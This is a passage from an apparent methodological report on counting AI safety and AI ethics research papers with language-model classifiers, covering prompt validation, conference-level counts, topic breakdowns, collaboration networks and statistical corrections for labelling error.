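Researchers write a prompt that defines each class and gives rules for the hard cases. They send the model one title and abstract at a time and ask it to choose exactly one class and give a short reason. The reason may not reflect how the model arrived at the label, but it often shows which part of the definition caused trouble. The researchers compare the model's labels with their own on a test set and revise the prompt where it fails. They then make no further changes to the prompt and run it on the whole corpus.

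If researchers revise a prompt until the model labels 200 hand-labelled papers well, they need a second hand-labelled set to measure the error rate, because the prompt will usually do better on those 200 papers than on the rest.

Silva documents the procedure in unusual detail and splits the labelling into two stages to save money. First, a cheap model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reads all 69,290 abstracts and returns a class, a confidence level and a sentence or two of justification for each. The 8,374 papers it labels safety or ethics then go through a longer prompt of about 4,100 words, with worked examples of borderline cases. Running the long prompt on every paper would have cost about five times as much.

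The second stage cut the number of safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182, so stopping after the first would have made the safety count 45% higher. The second stage can only remove papers, so if the first puts an ethics paper under safety, the second can drop it or leave it there but cannot move it to ethics. The model may record that another class would fit better, but Silva does not act on this.

Roytburg and Miller instead save money by having their model read only the papers that match at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms. The model can reject false matches, but this method misses any relevant paper that uses none of the terms.

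A model that reads every abstract can recognise papers on reward hacking or on gender stereotypes in chatbots, which the AI Index's keyword list would miss. It can also tell when an abstract mentions safety only to explain why the paper is about something else. Rules that depend on a paper's purpose, such as Silva's rule for social bias in language models, would be almost impossible to write as a keyword search.

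### Tests against human labels

In *AI on AI*, CSET researchers Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise AI papers. They treated the subject tags that authors choose on arXiv as the correct answers. They wrote nine prompts by combining three roles for the model (reader, researcher or expert) with three sets of instructions. GPT-3.5 labelled 5,000 papers and GPT-4, which cost about 20 times as much, labelled 2,500.

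| Instructions | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Label the paper AI or non-AI | 76–79% | 91% |
| Also: choose AI only if confident | 91% | 92–94% |
| Also: clearer directions for answering | 92% | 92–94% |

The role made little difference, but one sentence about confidence raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by at least 12 percentage points. Only about 16% of the papers in the full arXiv collection were about AI, so if the sample had a similar mix, labelling every paper "non-AI" would have been about 84% accurate. GPT-3.5 with the plain instructions was less accurate than that. Presumably it labelled far too many papers as AI, and the extra sentence helped by making it do so less often.

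The rule for doubtful cases changes the total. Toney-Wails and her co-authors exclude doubtful papers, while Silva's first stage includes them. Either rule can be sensible, but two teams using the same model and definition could get different shares if they chose different rules.

The models' stated confidence did little to help find the doubtful papers. Toney-Wails and colleagues asked for the probability that each paper was relevant to AI, and most answers were either 0.95 or 0.2. GPT-4's median answer was 0.95 even for papers it had correctly labelled as non-AI, so it may have been reporting confidence in its label instead of the paper's relevance.

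GPT-4 was right on 99% of the machine learning papers but only 84% of the robotics papers. The researchers suspected that its training data included some of the arXiv papers and their tags. If so, it would be less accurate on papers published after its training ended, which matter most for a new count.

They also used GPT's labels for about 76,000 papers from OpenAlex to train a smaller classifier, which would be much cheaper to run on millions of articles. It classified 82% of papers from 13 leading AI conferences as AI, compared with 73% for a classifier trained on the arXiv tags. But the test treated every conference paper as AI, so it measured only recall. Against GPT's own labels, the new classifier had a precision of 70% and a recall of 92%, so it would count about 131 AI papers for every 100 that GPT did.

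Recognising AI research is easier than deciding whether an AI paper is about safety. In *From Interpretability to Control*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 and Amazon's Nova Lite 2.0 sort 144 workshop papers into six overlapping topics, and compared the results with one author's labels. The models matched the author on 92% and 91% of the yes-or-no decisions. But on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.88 for privacy and only 0.53 and 0.51 for "Machine Ethics & Safety", the lowest of the six. A paper on attacks that weaken a model's safeguards, for example, could belong under safety, robustness or both. Only 20 of the papers ended up in the safety category, so a few disagreements could change its score considerably, but newer models evidently still have trouble with the boundary.

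The choice of model can change a count as much as the prompt does. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025), a survey of research on language technology for Africa, used two models to search the same 36,494 papers. GPT-4.1-mini marked 1,630 as relevant (4.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 2,281 (6.3%). The researchers checked Gemini's selections by hand and kept 1,902 (5.2%). If Gemini missed few relevant papers, its count was about 20% too high and GPT's about 14% too low. AI safety papers are about as rare in recent conference proceedings, and the field's boundaries are probably less clear.

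### Wording, versions and tuning

Some errors that look like a model's failures come from its instructions. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised only 80% of AI-related papers. It had been told to count a paper only if the authors had used AI as a method, but the study was also meant to include papers about AI, such as papers on regulating it. A better model would have followed these narrow instructions more closely and might have missed even more papers.

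Researchers agree less on whether small changes of wording matter when the definition stays the same. In *GPT as a Measurement Tool*, Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) tested GPT on more than 1,000 tasks that people had already labelled. They found it generally indistinguishable from human raters and saw no sign that the results depended on the exact prompting strategy. OpenAI supported the research, and Mokski worked there at the time.

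Baumann, Röttger and colleagues are much more worried in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025). They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are further to the right than another's. Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest about half the time. Missing a real difference was more common than finding one that didn't exist.

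The title refers to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Researchers who use language models can do the same by trying different models and prompts. By choosing among the models and a few paraphrased prompts, Baumann and colleagues could produce a significant difference in 94% of the cases where no real difference existed. Yet prompt choices explained less than 1% of the variation in errors. Both findings can be true because wording may matter little on average and still give someone who wants a particular answer enough attempts to get it.

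These results don't transfer directly to a count of safety papers. Baumann and colleagues found that errors were most common for differences near the threshold of statistical significance and less common for large effects. Rewording the prompt could produce a difference of half a percentage point between two conferences, but it is unlikely to produce a rise from below 1% to above 8%.

Tuning can distort a count even when nobody intends it to. Suppose a team tries eight prompts, gets safety shares between 5% and 9%, and keeps the prompt whose result looks most reasonable. The published figure then partly reflects what the team expected to find. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried. A fixed pass mark is another useful safeguard. *Where Does AI Innovation Go?* (2026), which classifies papers on AI and music, accepted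 the model's labels only if accuracy and F1 both reached 0.90 on a sample labelled by two people.

A high score can still overstate how well a prompt works. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini agreed closely with two of its authors on 150 papers, but they had already used those papers to calibrate their categories.

If a team extends a count by labelling each new year's papers with the latest model, a change in the model can look like a change in research. Relabelling every year with one version avoids this, if that version is still available. Strauss and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini, which outsiders can run only while OpenAI offers it. Silva used models with downloadable weights, which anyone can keep. A rerun of Silva's count may still not match exactly, because Silva left the models' temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at 1.0.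 Toney-Wails and colleagues set it to 0, so that the model gives its most likely answer.

### The conference tracker

The tracker covers every paper accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. DeepSeek V4 Flash classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: safety, ethics and fairness, reliability and explainability, or general capabilities. It put 2,328 of the 55,794 papers, or 4.2%, under safety.

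| Year | Labelled safety | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold and their share 25-fold. The share is the better measure of growth, but it starts from only nine safety papers in 2019. If the model missed another nine that year, the share rose only about 13-fold. Since 2023, when there were 101 safety papers, the share has risen about 5.5-fold. The pooled share of 4.2% doesn't describe any recent year well, because three-quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026.

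The missing conference, NeurIPS, is unlikely to reverse the rise. If it has as many papers as last year, fewer than 1% of them would have to be about safety for the 2026 share to fall back to 6.1%.

The counts from early years also put an upper limit on false positives. In 2019 the model labelled only 9 of 2,701 papers as safety, so even if all 9 were wrong, its false positive rate that year was about 0.3%. At the same rate, no more than about 40 of the 999 papers it labelled as safety in 2026 would be mistakes.

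But the rate may have gone up. Few conference papers in 2019 dealt with training or testing large language models, and many now do. A paper on tuning a chatbot to people's preferences might be about preventing harm or about giving better answers, and the two abstracts can look very similar. The tracker's makers acknowledge the boundaries are fuzzy and say they revised the prompt until it classified papers fairly by their criteria. They report no error rates from a hand-labelled sample, but they publish the prompts and the model's reason for every label, so a reader could check a sample.

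Silva's similar results are not independent confirmation, because the main labels in that study come from a newer model in the same DeepSeek family and use almost the same four classes. The two counts could therefore share mistakes.

**Topics.** The model also gave each safety paper one of 17 topics:

| Topic | Papers | Topic | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Scheming and deception | 34 |
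| Alignment training | 457 | Agent foundations | 27 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Policy and governance | 26 |
| Red teaming | 286 | Control | 9 |
| Safeguards | 199 | Strategy and forecasting | 8 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Model organisms | 5 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Biorisk | 3 |
| Monitoring | 53 | AI welfare | 2 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | | |

Agent foundations is theoretical work on how goal-directed systems reason and choose. Model organisms are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the behaviour.

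The four largest topics make up 73% of the papers. The five smallest, which include control and biorisk, have 27 papers between them, barely 1%, although control and biorisk are prominent in public arguments about catastrophic risk. These counts are low partly because each paper is assigned only one topic. A method for watching an untrusted model could be counted under monitoring even if its authors think of it as control. The tracker's makers also point out that researchers publish much of this work in preprints, reports and blog posts.

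Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. But Silva finds that interpretability was already well ahead in 2020. The most likely explanation is that Silva classifies the robustness of narrow vision models as reliability, which would remove much of the early robustness research from the safety class.

The tracker scores each paper on how central safety is to it, but not on how much the paper might reduce the risk of human extinction. Its makers left out the second score because they found that language models judged it poorly and people judged it inconsistently.

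To identify papers from the established safety community, the makers searched the full texts for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or just a mention. Of roughly 2,300 papers with available texts, about 600 had a confirmed link. Open Philanthropy, a large funder associated with effective altruism, is acknowledged in 120 papers, while the next most frequently acknowledged philanthropic funder appears in only 10.

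In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a detected link to the established community. In 2026, 150 of the 954 that the makers could retrieve had one. The number of papers without a detected link rose from 4 to 804, which accounts for about 85% of the increase. The makers estimate that they missed about a tenth of affiliations, which would raise the linked share for 2026 only from 16% to about 17%. A newer organisation missing from the list would also count as an outsider, but hundreds of papers from such organisations would be needed to change the result.

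The makers conclude that funders should now try to improve the quality and relevance of these newer researchers' work, instead of simply aiming for more papers. That is reasonable if the newcomers' papers are less useful for reducing risk, but the tracker does not measure usefulness.

### A database without a denominator

A former quantitative trader new to AI safety had Claude read safety papers published since 2020 to find relevant papers and datasets for practical projects. Claude summarised and tagged each paper, with the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 doing about 70% of the reading and Opus 4.6 the rest.

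Claude picked about 3,000 papers to read from some 8,000 candidates, which means it confidently recognised 38% of them as safety research. This is not an estimate of safety's share of AI research, because every candidate had already cited at least three known safety papers.

The database can't show growth reliably either. Many more safety papers existed by 2026 than in 2020, so later papers had more to cite and were more likely to qualify, even if researchers' interest in safety had not changed. The author warns that the collection favours recent papers and underrepresents work outside arXiv. Claude also scored the papers for novelty and applicability, but the author advises against relying on those scores and thinks most of the papers are not substantive.

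*The Guardrail*, a website that tracks new safety research, comes closer to being usable for a count. It collects papers from arXiv every day and uses Gemini 3 Flash to filter them for relevance and sort the relevant ones into ten areas and 52 narrower tags. If it collected every AI paper and kept a record of the ones it rejected, it could report each month what share of AI preprints are about safety, long before the conferences publish their proceedings.

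## Safety and ethics papers compared at the same conferences

The conference tracker measures only safety's share of papers, so it shows how fast safety research has grown but not how the field compares with AI ethics. Two studies apply one method to both fields, at many of the same conferences and over the same years, 2020 to 2025. Silva finds that ethics was well ahead for most of that period and that safety overtook it in 2025. Roytburg and Miller find about the same number of papers in each field and use them to measure how often researchers in the two fields work together.

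### Safety passes ethics in 2025

Silva's two stages of labelling left 6,408 confirmed safety and ethics papers. The figures below for 2021 to 2024 are the totals minus the counts for the first and last years.

| | Safety papers | Safety share | Ethics papers | Ethics share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% | 318 | 4.6% |
| 2021–2024 | 866 | 2.1% | 2,695 | 6.4% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% | 1,213 | 6.0% |
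| All six years | 2,182 | 3.1% | 4,226 | 6.1% |

Most of the growth in safety papers is recent. Their number rose from 160 (1.5%) in 2023 to 580 (4.0%) in 2024. Over the whole period, the number of safety papers rose 38-fold and their share rose 13-fold.

Ethics papers grew in number too, nearly quadrupling while the conferences nearly tripled in size. Their share of all papers stayed between about 5% and 7%. The share in 2025 was slightly below the average for the previous four years, so it may have stopped rising, but it did not collapse as safety research grew.

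Safety's lead over ethics in 2025 is only 69 papers, and its size depends heavily on which conferences are in the corpus. The seven machine learning and language conferences published 1,255 safety papers (6.4% of their total) and 836 ethics papers (4.2%). The other 377 ethics papers appeared at FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, which published 459 papers between them that year. Adding one or two more ethics conferences of that size could have put ethics back in front. A modest number of wrong labels could also move the date when safety overtook ethics overall by a year, but erasing safety's lead at the seven larger conferences would take several hundred wrong labels.

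The two fields also differ in where they publish. Over the six years, 97% of safety papers appeared at machine learning and language conferences, and only 63 appeared at the three ethics conferences. Ethics papers were more spread out, with 66% at the machine learning and language conferences, so a survey of AI ethics that covered only FAccT and AIES would miss about two-thirds of them. The share of ethics papers at the three ethics conferences fell from 40% in 2020–2022 to 32% in 2023–2025.

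### What the papers are about

Three topics account for 72% of safety papers in Silva's count: interpretability (761 papers), red teaming (422) and alignment training (398). Ethics papers are a little less concentrated, with 60% in the three largest topics: privacy (949), fairness in how systems allocate things such as loans (883), and stereotyping and other social bias (690).

Ethics papers cover different subjects at different conferences. At NeurIPS and ICML, almost half of them are about privacy, which has a large mathematical literature. Ethics papers at FAccT and AIES deal much more with governance, accountability and giving affected people a say, and machine learning conferences rarely publish papers on these subjects. The 4.2% figure for the larger conferences is therefore a poor measure of how much attention they give to the social questions that many people associate with AI ethics.

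Very few safety papers deal directly with the dangers that feature in public arguments about AI. Scheming and deception (14 papers), dangerous-capability evaluations (11), control (2) and biorisk (1) add up to 28, or 1.3% of the total. In the conference tracker, the same four topics make up 4.3% of safety papers.

Silva's numbers, like the tracker's, probably understate the amount of work, because they are based only on each paper's primary topic and leave out preprints and company reports. But they do show that the 6.4% is not the share of conference papers about preventing an AI catastrophe. Much of this research would be useful for ordinary products even if catastrophic risk turned out to be negligible.

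The mix of safety topics has changed as the field has grown. Work on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending, constraining and testing them rose from 18% to 60%. Silva links this change to the spread of chatbots. The 2020 percentages can mislead because they are based on only 34 papers. Silva writes that agent foundations "almost disappeared", as it fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%, but the number of papers on it rose from six to about eight. Its share fell because the rest of the field grew much faster.

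Safety and ethics papers also rely on different methods and evidence. A paper can appear in several rows of this table:

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

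Only about one in ten ethics papers involves a study of people, but that is about ten times the rate for safety papers. More than two-thirds of ethics papers use automated metrics.

Silva also finds that 78% of ethics abstracts and 11% of safety abstracts mention a harm that AI causes to people or social groups. Some of this gap is inevitable because ethics is defined as research on such harms. Under the coding rules, an abstract also doesn't count as mentioning a harm if it refers only to "harmful content" or to catastrophic risks such as human extinction.

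The differences within safety are more informative. Only 2% of interpretability papers mention harm to people, compared with 17% of papers on alignment training and 22% of those on red teaming. The share across all safety papers was 10.6% in 2020–2022 and 11.3% in 2023–2025, so papers by newcomers to safety mention such harm about as often as earlier papers did.

### The argument about racial harm

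Silva and Oduro made their count to test an argument from Black studies. They draw on Sylvia Wynter, who holds that the modern West treats the white middle-class man as if he stood for all humanity and puts Black people outside it. Silva and Oduro argue that the scope of AI safety works similarly, because it determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts only as bias. They point out that most companies' safety frameworks require action if a model could help build a biological weapon, but not if it systematically disadvantages Black users in housing or employment. NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks are exceptions that cover discrimination.

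Silva and Oduro also follow Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in tracing the safety movement's ideas about intelligence to eugenics. A count of abstracts can't test that history, but it can test what the argument implies about current research. Silva and Oduro specify which results would have contradicted them, such as a rise in research on race at the larger conferences alongside the rise in safety research.

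The comparison includes 254 papers that treat race as a central or substantial subject, of which 139 appeared at the three ethics conferences, 85 at language conferences and 30 at the four machine learning conferences. Only eight of the 2,182 safety abstracts mention race, six of them just as a dataset attribute, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. Only three of the 254 papers on race have abstracts that describe the racial harm even partly in the vocabulary of safety.

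Several papers report that safety measures such as toxicity filters, hate-speech classifiers or alignment training harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The papers describe this as an ethics problem, though a safety researcher might see it as a safety failure.

Some of this result may follow from the definitions, since Silva's rule for social bias puts most research on social bias in language models under ethics. Silva and Oduro therefore rest their argument on three measures that they consider independent of the classes: mentions of race in safety papers, the vocabulary for racial harm, and where the papers appear.

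The first of these isn't fully independent, because it covers only the papers left under safety after the rule had put most research on bias elsewhere. It also lacks a comparison, since the codebook has a field for race but none for gender or religion. The count therefore can't show whether safety abstracts leave out race in particular or people in general. Only 11% of them mention harm to anyone, so a general omission of people must explain much of the result.

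The vocabulary measure has a different problem. "Bias" and "discrimination" are the usual words for racial harm, and both are in the ethics vocabulary, so a paper about racial harm would count as an ethics paper unless it used rather unusual language.

The strongest evidence is where the papers appear. Silva and Oduro compare the share of race-focused papers that appeared at three ethics conferences (55%) with those conferences' share of the corpus (2.5%). This exaggerates the contrast, because about 34% of all ethics papers appeared there. Research on race is still clearly more concentrated at these conferences than ethics research in general, and it is scarce at the conferences where most safety research appears.

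Safety research does not seem to have displaced ethics research on race. The number of race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, faster than the conferences grew, and their share of ethics research stayed between 5% and 7%. The figures support the claim that safety researchers rarely take up racial harm, but not the claim that fewer people study it because of safety's rise.

### Pure and mixed papers

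Roytburg and Miller found 11,831 papers with their keyword lists and kept 6,442 after a language model checked them. To measure how separate the two fields are, they scored each paper by the share of its matched keywords that were safety keywords. A paper that scores 1 is pure safety, one that scores 0 is pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. For example, an abstract that matched the safety keywords "jailbreaking" and "guardrails" and the ethics keyword "hate speech" would score two-thirds.

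By this rule, 2,874 papers are pure safety (44.6%), 2,959 are pure ethics (45.9%) and 609 are mixed (9.5%). This even split differs greatly from Silva's two-to-one ratio, mainly because Roytburg and Miller count robustness and explainability as safety.

The score also depends only on vocabulary and doesn't use the language model's earlier classification of each paper as safety or ethics by its main focus. "Explainability" is on the safety list, so a study of how to explain a refused loan to the applicant could be scored as pure safety if it contained no other listed term. "Testing" and "validation" are also on the safety list, and either could cause an ethics paper to be scored as mixed.

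The yearly totals rise from 510 papers in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024 and then drop to 1,275 in 2025, but the 2025 data lack NeurIPS and ICML, which had supplied 28% of the relevant papers in the earlier years. Other proceedings are probably missing as well. Roytburg and Miller list 583 AIES papers for the whole period, while Silva counts 529 up to 2024 and another 238 in 2025. Roytburg and Miller also downloaded their records for the language conferences on 11 October 2025, before that year's EMNLP, one of the largest. Their study therefore can't confirm or contradict the crossing in 2025.

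The two studies also disagree about where this research is most common. In Roytburg and Miller's figures, 5.9% of papers at the four machine learning conferences concern safety or ethics, compared with 4.1% at the language processing conferences. Silva's totals imply 6.2% at the machine learning conferences and 10.9% at the language processing ones. Silva leaves out workshops and Findings, whose papers may be less likely to concern safety or ethics.

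Roytburg and Miller's filters may be another cause, because their results varied widely between conferences. At NeurIPS, 12.8% of papers matched a keyword, and the language model kept about half of those. At ICLR, which publishes similar research, only 5.8% matched, and the model kept 98%. There is no obvious reason for the two conferences' abstracts to differ so much, so comparisons between individual conferences in this study need some caution.

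### Who works with whom

To study collaboration, Roytburg and Miller scored each author based on their papers and linked coauthors. They dropped everyone with only one paper in the collection, which left 4,564 of the 20,690 authors. Of these, 27% had published only pure safety papers, 22% had published only pure ethics papers, and 51% were mixed.

Roytburg and Miller's best-known result is that 83.1% of the links between authors stay within one field. Their other percentages help explain how this can be consistent with the 51%, which suggests that links to mixed authors should be common. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links are to other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' links are to other ethics researchers. Suppose 100 links join two safety researchers. To match those percentages, about 36 links must join a safety researcher to an ethics researcher,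 and 77 must join two ethics researchers. Then 177 of the 213 links, or 83.1%, are within a field.

That allows for only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller must have either left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each of them to one field. If the mixed authors were left out, the 83.1% covers only about half of the authors in the network. If they were assigned to one field, many of the links counted as "within" a field involve people who have worked in both.

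The figure is still well above chance. If authors chose collaborators without regard to field, about 51% of links would join two people on the same side. But some clustering is automatic, because an author's score comes from the same papers that create the links. Two people who wrote all their papers together, for example, will always have the same score. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among authors and by rewiring the links. Both procedures break the connection between scores and links, so neither accounts for the automatic clustering. A better check would shuffle the labels among papers and recalculate the authors' scores.

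Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 53%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the co-authorship network as a whole, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else.

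The distance measure suggests a weaker divide than the 83.1% figure does. Of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% are connected within five steps in the network, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But the share is only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, against 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly farther from one another than from safety researchers, so ethics looks more like a loose collection of small groups than a single closed group.

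Another test of the divide, independent of co-authorship, is whether papers in one field discuss the other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* compares all the FAccT and AIES papers up to July 2025 with a similar number of safety papers, using a language model to read the full texts. It reports that 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. Only 4.6% of papers engage with the other field in any depth or bring the two fields' concerns together.

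The study classes the remaining 95.4% as "disengagement", which it describes as a deliberate refusal to engage. That description seems too strong. The class includes every paper with low scores for engagement and integration, and someone writing about facial recognition may have had no reason to discuss AI systems that deceive their developers.

Only about 1.5% of the ethics papers and 0.3% of the safety papers reject the other field's approach outright. Most engagement between the fields concerns how to frame and prioritise catastrophic risk, though their most direct exchanges are about whose values an AI system should follow. They rarely discuss technical robustness with each other. About a fifth of the papers that don't engage with the other field propose ways to make models more robust, but none of the 91 papers that confront the other field or try to connect the two does so.

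### What FAccT publishes

Researchers have examined the contents of FAccT more closely than those of any other conference. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) sorted its 224 papers and abstracts from 2018 to 2021 by hand. A paper could belong to several topics, and 69% dealt with fairness, 26% with accountability, 26% with transparency and 17% with long-term impact. The most common subtopic of "long-term impact" was trust and disinformation, so the category had little to do with superintelligence.

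FAccT's early papers were more technical than its reputation might suggest. Laufer and colleagues classed 61% of them as science and engineering and 30% as humanities, social science or the arts. Most of the work on fairness concerned unequal outcomes between groups, and researchers often tested their methods on the same few public datasets, such as one of American incomes and another of criminal defendants. Researchers working on accountability focused on technical audits and industry standards and wrote little about regulation. But accountability, law and social science became more prominent over the four years, which fits Silva's finding that ethics papers at FAccT and AIES now cover a wide range of topics.

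Laufer and colleagues asked people involved in FAccT which further values its research should address, and the answers included safety, privacy, dignity and sustainability. Only 60 of the 918 people invited responded, so the survey can't show how common the interest in safety was. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* reports that papers on jailbreaks and data poisoning have appeared at FAccT and AIES more recently.

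*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found 241 articles at FAccT and AIES that used the word "trustworthiness" somewhere in the text. The review excluded literature reviews and short abstracts, and only 43 articles met its criteria for contributing to an understanding of trustworthiness. A full-text search for the word would therefore have counted more than five times as many papers. In those 43, the review found that researchers still concentrated on technical qualities such as robustness and gave less attention to the social setting in which people use a system.

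FAccT's research also focuses heavily on Western populations. Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), in *WEIRD FAccTs*, examined how Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic the conference is. Three of the same researchers later found that 84% of FAccT studies looked only at Western populations, compared with 76% at CHI, the main conference on how people use computers, and 37% at ICWSM, a social media conference. *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026), a history of ICWSM, cites these figures. FAccT can therefore publish many ethics papers but very little research on how AI affects most of the world's people.

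## Checking the labels and correcting the count

Silva found that safety overtook ethics in 2025 by 69 papers, a lead small enough that wrong labels could reverse it. To find out how many labels are wrong, someone has to read papers and compare their own labels with the machine's. How much this check reveals depends on which papers they read.

### Drawing the sample

A random sample of the whole corpus is the simplest choice, but it wastes effort when safety papers are rare. If 5% of papers are about safety, a team that reads 1,000 papers will find about 50 safety papers, and recall estimated from those 50 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

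A stratified sample, in which the team draws separately from papers with and without the safety label, usually works better. Suppose a method has labelled 643 papers as safety in a corpus of 10,000. The team reads 200 of these and finds that 141 are about safety, so precision is about 70%. It also reads 800 of the other 9,357 papers and finds four safety papers that the method missed.

To estimate recall, the team has to scale both sample results up to the full corpus. About 453 of the 643 labelled papers are correct, and four misses in the sample of 800 imply about 47 among the other 9,357 papers. Recall is therefore 453 out of 500, or 91%. The unscaled sample counts would give 141 out of 145, or 97%.

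The recall estimate is imprecise because it relies on only four missed papers, found in a sample of 800. That result is compatible with about 13 to 120 missed papers in the whole corpus, which puts recall between 79% and 97%.

The weights can be very unequal. To check the first stage of labelling, Silva drew 100 papers from each of the four classes. Each sampled safety paper represents 32 papers in the corpus, while each one sampled from the two rejected classes represents about 300 on average. Finding one missed safety paper among the 200 sampled from the rejected classes would therefore add roughly 300 to the estimated number of misses.

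*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient design, which Pinterest uses to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. The design is more likely to select items that a model scores as risky, and it gives those items proportionally less weight in the estimate. Someone checking a count of safety papers could do the same by drawing extra papers from the unlabelled ones that contain a word such as "alignment".

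Readers should label the papers before they see the machine's labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people tagged excerpts from community conversations, and some of these people were shown suggestions from a language model. Those who saw suggestions adopted many of them, and the models then scored significantly better when judged against the assisted labels. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster. Experts reading abstracts may be harder to sway than these crowdworkers, but many papers on the edge of AI safety have more than one defensible label, which makes a plausible suggestion easy to accept.

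It also helps to have two people label the same papers independently, because some of the machine's apparent errors may come from disagreement about the definition, as may have happened at ETO.

### Test sets with too many safety papers

Researchers often test a method on equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant papers. This is a reasonable way to measure recall, but it makes precision look much too good. If *s* is the true share of safety papers, precision is

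recall × *s* / (recall × *s* + false positive rate × (1 − *s*)).

With a recall of 90.7% and a false positive rate of 2%, precision is 98% when half the papers are about safety, 70% when 5% are, and 31% when 1% are. The error rates are the same in all three cases, but when safety papers are rarer, there are more irrelevant papers to mislabel as safety.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect with a rule that infers economic announcements from sudden moves in stock-index futures. They could check every detection against official calendars. Precision was 100% when all of the candidate dates were real announcements and 91% when 82% were real. It was 18% when only about 10% were real, far below the 95% or so that someone would expect from averaging the first two results.

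Even with a very low false positive rate, most of the items a classifier accepts can be wrong if the category is rare. *Language ID in the Wild* (2020) describes a hypothetical program that recognises a rare language with 99% precision on a balanced test set and wrongly accepts one in 10,000 pages in other languages. If 10,000 of the web's 100 billion pages are in the rare language, the program will collect about ten million wrong pages, and less than 0.1% of what it collects will be in that language.

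Researchers are prone to this mistake with unbalanced topics because, as *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) explains, they often keep every example of the rare class and discard most of the others. They can still use the formula above to recalculate precision for the real share, but in a count of safety papers, that share is what they are trying to find out.

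### Two corrections

If a team has measured precision and recall on a proper sample, it can correct the number of papers directly. Multiplying the papers labelled by precision gives the number of correct labels. These are only the fraction of all safety papers that the method found, so dividing by recall gives the total:

corrected count = papers labelled × precision / recall.

In the example above, 643 × 0.705 / 0.907 is 500.

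A different correction uses the false positive rate instead of precision. The observed share has two parts, the safety papers that the method found and the other papers that it wrongly labelled:

observed share = recall × *s* + false positive rate × (1 − *s*).

Solving for *s* gives

corrected share = (observed share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Machine learning researchers call it "adjusted count", according to *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021), and they refer to using the raw total as "classify and count".

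The table applies the formula to 10,000 papers, of which 500 are about safety. The recall of 90.7% and the false positive rate of 41.3% come from Roytburg and Miller's test of their safety keywords.

| | False positive rate 41.3% | False positive rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers labelled | 453 | 453 |
| Other papers labelled | 3,924 | 190 |
| All papers labelled | 4,377 | 643 |
| Observed share | 43.8% | 6.4% |
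| Precision | 10% | 70% |
| Corrected share | 5% | 5% |

The formula recovers the right share in both columns, but only because the error rates are exact. If the team had estimated them from 75 safety papers and 75 others, the corrected share would be 5% give or take 21 percentage points in the left column and 3.4 in the right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that when recall and the false positive rate are close together, the formula divides by a small number, which magnifies any error in the rates.

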